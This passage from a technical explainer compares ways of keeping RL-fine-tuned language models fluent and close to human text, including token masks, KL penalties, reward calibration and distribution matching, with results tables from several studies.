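Suppose that after "The ship sailed", the copy gives "home" a probability of 60 percent, "on" 25 percent, "away" 10 percent and "lantern" 5 percent. Setting *p* to 0.9 keeps the first three words and blocks "lantern". The policy never generates "lantern" here, so a faulty reward can't reinforce it.

Because the copy is periodically updated to match the policy, this mask prevents sudden changes better than gradual ones. If training makes "away" steadily more common, the next copy will rank it higher, and the mask could eventually exclude "home". Ramamurthy and colleagues wanted the mask to change so that it would reflect what the policy had learned about the task. They tested it by training GPT-2 to continue film reviews positively, and measured naturalness by perplexity.

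| Training | Positive sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 0.605 | 33.5 |
| NLPO with KL penalty | 0.637 | 32.7 |
| PPO without KL penalty | 0.859 | 37.6 |
| NLPO without KL penalty | 0.853 | 36.8 |

The mask lowered perplexity by only 0.8, with or without the penalty. Removing the penalty raised perplexity by about 4, so the penalty had a much larger effect than the mask. However, human raters preferred NLPO to PPO on all four tasks they judged when both methods followed supervised training.

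The discount factor had a larger effect than either. Ramamurthy and colleagues normally used 0.95, and setting it to 1 raised NLPO's perplexity from 32.7 to 43.7 without improving sentiment. This is probably because at 0.95, a reward 40 tokens away shrinks to 13 percent of its size, while a token's own KL penalty counts in full. Discounting therefore strengthens the penalty relative to the reward early in a text.

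How well a mask or a penalty works also depends on the model behind it. On two tasks, writing a sentence that uses given words and describing a table, the untrained model did so badly that the penalty pushed the policy toward nonsense, and the policy learned to repeat parts of the input. Supervised training before the reward training reduced the problem because the penalty then held the policy close to a competent model.

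Others have used a fixed mask. Martin, Quispe and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Natural Language Generation from Scratch*, use a separate pretrained language model to determine which words the policy may choose. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), which trains models to combine *N* numbers into a target value *K*, restricts the policy to the reference model's top-p tokens. Its KL penalty had not worked with a learned reward model, because a strong penalty stopped the policy from learning and a weak one let performance drop. With the fixed mask, performance improved for 2,500 updates but then fell below the baseline, as the policy wrote answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

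A mask checks one token at a time, so a sequence of permitted tokens can still form a very strange text. If a policy picks ten tokens in a row that each have a probability of 5 percent, the sequence has a probability of about 1 in 10 trillion.

### Choosing among whole sentences

The same limitation applies when a policy picks from a frozen generator's candidates, as in the story system that chose among 25 sentences. A sentence with probability *q* appears among 25 candidates with probability at most 25*q*, so the policy can make it at most 25 times as common. This strongly protects against gibberish that the generator almost never writes. But the factors multiply over successive sentences, so a particular combination of five can become nearly 10 million times as common, and the story as a whole may be unusual even if every sentence in it is ordinary.

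Lewis and colleagues also tested this approach. Before each turn, their imitation model wrote ten possible messages and simulated five continuations of each. It then sent the message with the highest average score. This raised its score against people from 4.7 to 5.2 without reward training, but required 50 simulated conversations per turn.

To test how human the choices were, Lewis and colleagues had each system rank 2,083 human messages and recorded the position of the one a person had actually sent. Its average position was 522 for the imitation model and 844 with the simulations. They point out that the lower ranking with simulations could reflect a different strategy rather than worse language. Still, when they combined the simulations with reward training, the model would open with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer. Both parts are normal English, but human partners found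 the combination frustrating.

### Three remedies on the same problems

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, compared a language reward, restricted sampling and a broader training mix in one setting. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K problems in Ukrainian. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model's reasoning switched almost entirely to English. They think this happened because the model occasionally used English by chance and succeeded more often when it did, so training reinforced the words it had used.

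Two of the remedies restrict sampling during training. One allows only the top-p tokens. The other lowers the *temperature*, a number that divides the token scores before the softmax. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. The table also includes results on MATH500, a harder set of problems not used in training.

| Training | GSM8K accuracy | Ukrainian words in GSM8K reasoning | MATH500 accuracy |
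|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 82.9% | 35.6% |
| Ukrainian problems, no remedy | 70.9% | 0.3% | 47.6% |
| Top-p of 0.8 | 64.2% | 81.9% | 35.8% |
| Temperature of 0.8 | 65.6% | 81.2% | 37.4% |
| Korean problems added | 72.1% | 0.0% | 42.0% |
| Korean, Chinese and English problems added | 63.5% | 79.6% | 33.2% |

The remedies that kept the reasoning in Ukrainian preserved more than half of the accuracy gain on GSM8K but almost none of the gain on the harder problems, so most of the gain there depended on the switch to English. Adding one more language did not help.

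In Park and colleagues' experiments, the language-consistency reward almost completely prevented the switch but reduced the gain in accuracy. They plot this result without giving a final figure, and they rate the reward above the other remedies. In a separate test on Korean general-knowledge questions, a model trained with the reward scored 31.0 percent, compared with 31.5 percent without it.

### Aiming for a human score

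The methods so far leave the policy looking for the highest reward. Rita and colleagues changed this by asking for the reward that a human text would get. Their method, reward calibration from demonstration, needs a human text *y*<sub>d</sub> for every training prompt *x*. If *R* is the original reward, the new one is

$$R'(x,y)=-\bigl(R(x,y)-R(x,y_d)\bigr)^2$$

In the previous section's example, a scorer gave a plain continuation 0, a good one 1 and gibberish 3. If the human continuation scores 1, the new rewards are −1, 0 and −4. The gibberish now gets the lowest reward, even though the scorer still overrates it.

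The method removes the incentive to seek extreme scores, but it doesn't directly reward natural text. Gibberish that scored 1 would get the same reward as the good continuation.

In the Wikipedia experiment, the new reward stopped the loops. The AI judge rated 32 percent of the texts as human-written, up from 20 percent before training. For film reviews, the calibrated model wrote about as naturally as one trained directly on the human reviews and was better at writing positive reviews. A KL penalty could also produce good reviews, but only after a search for the right coefficient. The summarisation results show a weakness.

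| Summaries | Reward-model score | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.14 | 40 |
| Highest reward, no KL penalty | 5.64 | 95 |
| Highest reward, tuned KL penalty | 3.92 | 136 |
| Human score as target | 4.17 | 138 |
| Human score and human length as targets | 4.23 | 39 |

The first calibrated model's summaries matched the human score almost exactly but were more than three times as long as the human summaries. Adding length as a second target fixed this, but the designer has to notice such a difference before correcting it. A length penalty tuned by hand came equally close to the human summaries in the AI judge's ratings, so calibration mainly reduces tuning rather than improving the text.

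The same formula could limit padding when the reward measures progress. If a human solution's step scores add up to 4.75 and fifty empty steps add up to 10, the empty steps would receive a reward of about −28. Rita and colleagues did not try this. The formula would also penalise a solution that made more real progress than the human one, so it would not train a policy to outperform its examples.

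### Matching a chosen distribution

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, start by specifying how often the generator should write each kind of text. The target is the distribution that meets these requirements while staying as close as possible to the original model ρ:

$$p(y)\propto\rho(y)\,e^{\sum_i\lambda_i\phi_i(y)}$$

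Each feature φ<sub>i</sub> is 1 if a text has a certain property and 0 if it doesn't. The program adjusts the numbers λ<sub>i</sub> until each property is as common as the designer wants.

Suppose we want half of the ship stories to end with "sank", which the original model writes 20 percent of the time. The odds of "sank" must rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so λ is ln 4, or about 1.39. The two happy endings keep their original ratio of 5:3, so "came home" now has a probability of 31 percent and "reached port" 19 percent.

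A KL-penalised reward of 1 for "sank" has the same optimum if β happens to be 0.72. With distribution matching, the designer chooses the 50 percent directly. The training also differs, because it minimises forward KL from the target to the policy, not reverse KL. Each sampled text has the weight

$$\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}-1$$

At the start, this weight is +1.5 for "sank" and −0.375 for the other endings. Once the policy matches the target, every weight is zero and training no longer changes the policy. Subtracting the 1, which acts as a baseline, was the main practical contribution of the work.

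Korbak and colleagues used a small GPT-2 to compare methods on six tasks, such as including a certain word or writing about politics. With REINFORCE, the model quickly met the requirements, but its texts lost much of their variety. Adding a KL penalty reduced this effect, though the texts still became less varied and training was unstable. Distribution matching kept the model closer to the original and its texts varied. The measures of variety count repeated words and phrases, so they don't show how natural the texts seemed to readers.

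The weights can be very noisy. One task required the word "WikiLeaks", which the original model used in about 1 text in 100,000. If every text must contain it, the first text that does gets a weight of 99,999, and all the others get −1. Even for "amazing", which was ten times as common, the method needed a million samples to get the word into half of its texts. Without the baseline and with the same batch size, it never reached half. Distribution matching therefore needs help with rare goals as much as an outcome reward does.

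### Protection and cost

The methods protect different things, so a developer may need more than one of them.

| Method | What it protects | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised updates on human examples | The ability to write like the examples | Needs good examples, and the policy can still write other text too |
| Updates on pretraining text | Skills outside the rewarded task | Extra computation, with little direct control over answers |
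| Language-consistency reward | The language of the reasoning | Some accuracy, especially in languages the model knows less well |
| Log-probability as a fluency score | Predictable wording | Variety, and sometimes sense |
| Mask from an updated copy | Against sudden, unlikely words | Protection against gradual drift |
| Mask from a frozen model | Each word in its context | Rare words that the task may need |
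| Choice among a frozen generator's candidates | Each sentence | Computation for every text, and anything the generator never proposes |
| Human reward levels as the target | Against extreme, mistaken scores | The incentive to do better than the examples |
| Distribution matching | Variety and chosen proportions | Many more samples when the goal is rare |
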